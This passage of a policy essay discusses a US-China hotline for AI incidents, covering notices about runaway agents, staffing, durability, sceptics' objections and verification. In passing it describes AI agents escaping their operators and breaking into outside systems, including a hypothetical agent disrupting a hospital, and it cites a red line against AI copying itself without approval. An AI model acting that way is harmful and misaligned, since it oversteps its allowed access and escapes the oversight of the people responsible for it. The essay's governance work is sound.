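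A government could attack a hospital and then claim it was an accident, so the other side may not believe a notice. If the Americans announce that the agent will stop at 3.10 p.m. and the traffic ends at 3.10, Chinese engineers learn that the message came from someone who controls the agent. This doesn't show that the intrusion was accidental, because an attacker would also control the agent. Instructions for blocking the agent are better evidence when they arrive early, since a government in the middle of an attack has little reason to help its victim end it. They are still not proof, and a false notice would be easier to send if the attack had already achieved its aim.

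**Who answers.** Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building a fuller crisis system later. Xiao, the deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, says both countries face a difficulty because the people who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to deal with a foreign government.

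The obvious American body to handle incident reports is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so Chinese officials might fear that details of an accident would be used to write the next restriction. A rule against passing incident reports to export-control officials would reduce that fear, though China could not check that Americans obeyed it. In China, the national computer emergency response team has relevant experience because it helped write the country's AI safety framework.

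The technical staff who take the call will need advance permission to send the first notice. If they must wait for a minister's approval, a refusal to talk like the one during the balloon crisis would stop them from communicating too.

### Conditions that might make it last

One proposal is for the two governments to promise to keep an incident channel open regardless of other disputes, including those over trade and Taiwan, but nobody can enforce that promise. China suspended arms control talks in 2024 over Taiwan. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi raised both AI safety and Taiwan, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not publicly make one depend on the other, but raising both in the same meeting makes it easier to link them later.

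Xiao recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This might improve the mood of the meeting, but it is also a mild form of linkage because it gives a government that dislikes export controls a reason to seek another meeting. The data-centre rule did not stop the presidents from discussing AI in Shenzhen, and a warning line should depend even less than a summit does on the timing of trade measures.

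A channel for AI warnings would be more likely to survive a dispute if both sides needed it equally than if they only promised to keep it open. The need for these warnings may be more balanced than the need for military talks, which China could end without losing much. American companies' AI agents have already broken into outside systems, which gives China a reason to want warnings. American officials worry about what criminals could do with powerful Chinese models that anyone can download. But the balance will disappear if one side comes to think the other causes nearly all the accidents.

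**Narrow scope.** A channel that handles only dangerous incidents exposes few secrets and is of little use as a bargaining chip. Xiao would give the wider dialogue a much longer agenda, including fraud, deepfakes, child safety and the effect of AI on jobs, and regards these social questions as perhaps the easiest for showing goodwill. Even so, the channel needs its own agreement, so that a deadlock over deepfakes can't hold up a warning about a hospital.

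Xiao suggests an addition that could fit within a narrow scope. The governments would identify protected kinds of infrastructure, with hospitals a natural first choice, and explore voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The lists would probably stay short. As Werbach (2025) explains in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws or recruiting spies through persuasive messages, are also valuable to armies and intelligence agencies, and neither government is likely to give them up.

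Some incidents will also not fit neatly within a narrow channel's scope. If the agent in Chengdu had escaped from a military contractor, staff on a civilian line might not have been allowed to say anything. They should at least be able to confirm that the message has gone to the military channel.

**Permanent technical staff.** Officials who run a communication line every day can keep it working when ministers refuse to meet, and they learn how their counterparts write and what they mean. The AI talks of 2024 had no such staff. Xiao also proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly, which would give the two teams a reason to stay in contact between emergencies. But governments can easily leave a small office unfunded, and its experts may have little influence on the officials who decide whether to retaliate.

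Domestic reporting duties are the most robust of the conditions, because neither country needs the other's consent to impose them. A law that makes companies report runaway agents would help a government protect its own hospitals even if the other side never answered a call. It would also last longer than a summit promise. Without such a law, a government could honestly tell its rival that it knew of no incident when the company responsible had not told anyone. American law currently has the larger gap because it depends on individual states.

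Unofficial dialogues could serve as a reserve if official talks break down. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began talks between experts on AI and security in October 2019. According to China Focus, they have held twelve rounds despite a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Private foundations pay for the talks, so neither government can end them by cutting a budget. In August 2024 the participants published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. Negotiators could use it as a starting point when they have to define a term such as "incident" in both languages.

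A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading scientists from both countries five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval.

Accounts of these contacts differ. In the China Focus essay, a recent graduate argues that research cooperation on AI governance grew stronger while official relations worsened. The evidence is a list of meetings and joint publications, with no count from earlier years for comparison. Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the Brookings talks, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some fear attending will cause trouble with future travel. Both could be right if a few well-funded dialogues continue while ordinary contact shrinks.

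Even dialogues that work well have limited influence. In Washington, the safety researchers who attend them and the security experts who brief Congress mostly work separately. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, which helps them reach officials but makes Western scientists wonder whose views they are hearing. China Focus suggests appointing people to pass results from the dialogues to the standards bodies in each country, which would help with definitions and test methods. In an emergency, a professor with a good contact in Beijing could relay a message but could not say whether the US government had ordered an intrusion.

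**Review dates.** An agreement on AI incidents will go out of date quickly. A text from 2024 might have covered chatbots and missed agents. The governments should review definitions and thresholds at least once a year, but the agreement itself should continue unless one side gives notice. The 1972 naval agreement on incidents at sea worked much this way. An expiry date would give each government a regular chance to demand something in return for staying. A review in January 2027 would be unwise because the trade truce expires that month.

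### What the sceptics get right

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI agreements in order to break them. In their view, American courts and agencies would enforce the rules at home, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored them. China would also gain from slowing everyone else, they argue, because it trails in advanced models and chips. They compare the violations they expect from China with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

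The different reach of the law in the two countries is a problem for any limit on AI development. But the history is less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, since measurements from 1988 supported earlier findings that Moscow had complied with the limit on underground nuclear tests. Their argument is also weaker against an incident channel, which would not slow anyone's research. China could abuse the channel by asking questions meant to reveal how well Americans detect intrusions, or by calling a deliberate attack an accident. These risks are good reasons to limit what each message contains, but they don't show that the United States would be safer without the channel.

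Beijing's interest in loosening the chip controls is easier to document. Chinese officials raised it in Geneva in 2024. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Xi's team should negotiate "night and day" with friendly officials in Washington. A dialogue on AI risks gives them another place to negotiate. Keeping trade negotiators out of the incident channel would help, but for now the same two men lead both the trade talks and the AI talks.

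American reluctance to share information could weaken the channel just as much. If American officials treat every detail of an accident as a trade secret or an intelligence source, their notices will be too vague to reassure anyone. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would count it as progress if the two sides just explained how they see the risks.

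The hardest objection is that nobody can verify compliance. Dodge and Hochberg say that the secrecy around commercial models makes effective checks impossible. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that inspectors should check chips instead. Chip inspections are a reasonable way to verify limits on training, at least until better algorithms make small clusters dangerous, but they can't show whether a government is hiding accidents.

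American officials would learn very little from silence on the channel, because China might have had nothing to report or might be concealing something. Suppose they think there is an even chance that China will honour the agreement, and that an honest China would have something to report in one year out of five. If a dishonest China would never report anything, a year without a notice should lower their estimate only from 50 to about 44 per cent (0.4/0.9).

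When an accident crosses the border, the victim can see it and check whether the other country sent a notice. If engineers in Ohio trace a hospital failure to a Chinese company's agent, they can judge how well the channel works by whether a notice arrives, and whether it comes before they finish tracing the traffic. The two governments could also practise with an invented hospital failure. This would show whether anyone answers, how long a reply takes and whether the two teams understand the form in the same way, without exposing a real weakness in either country.
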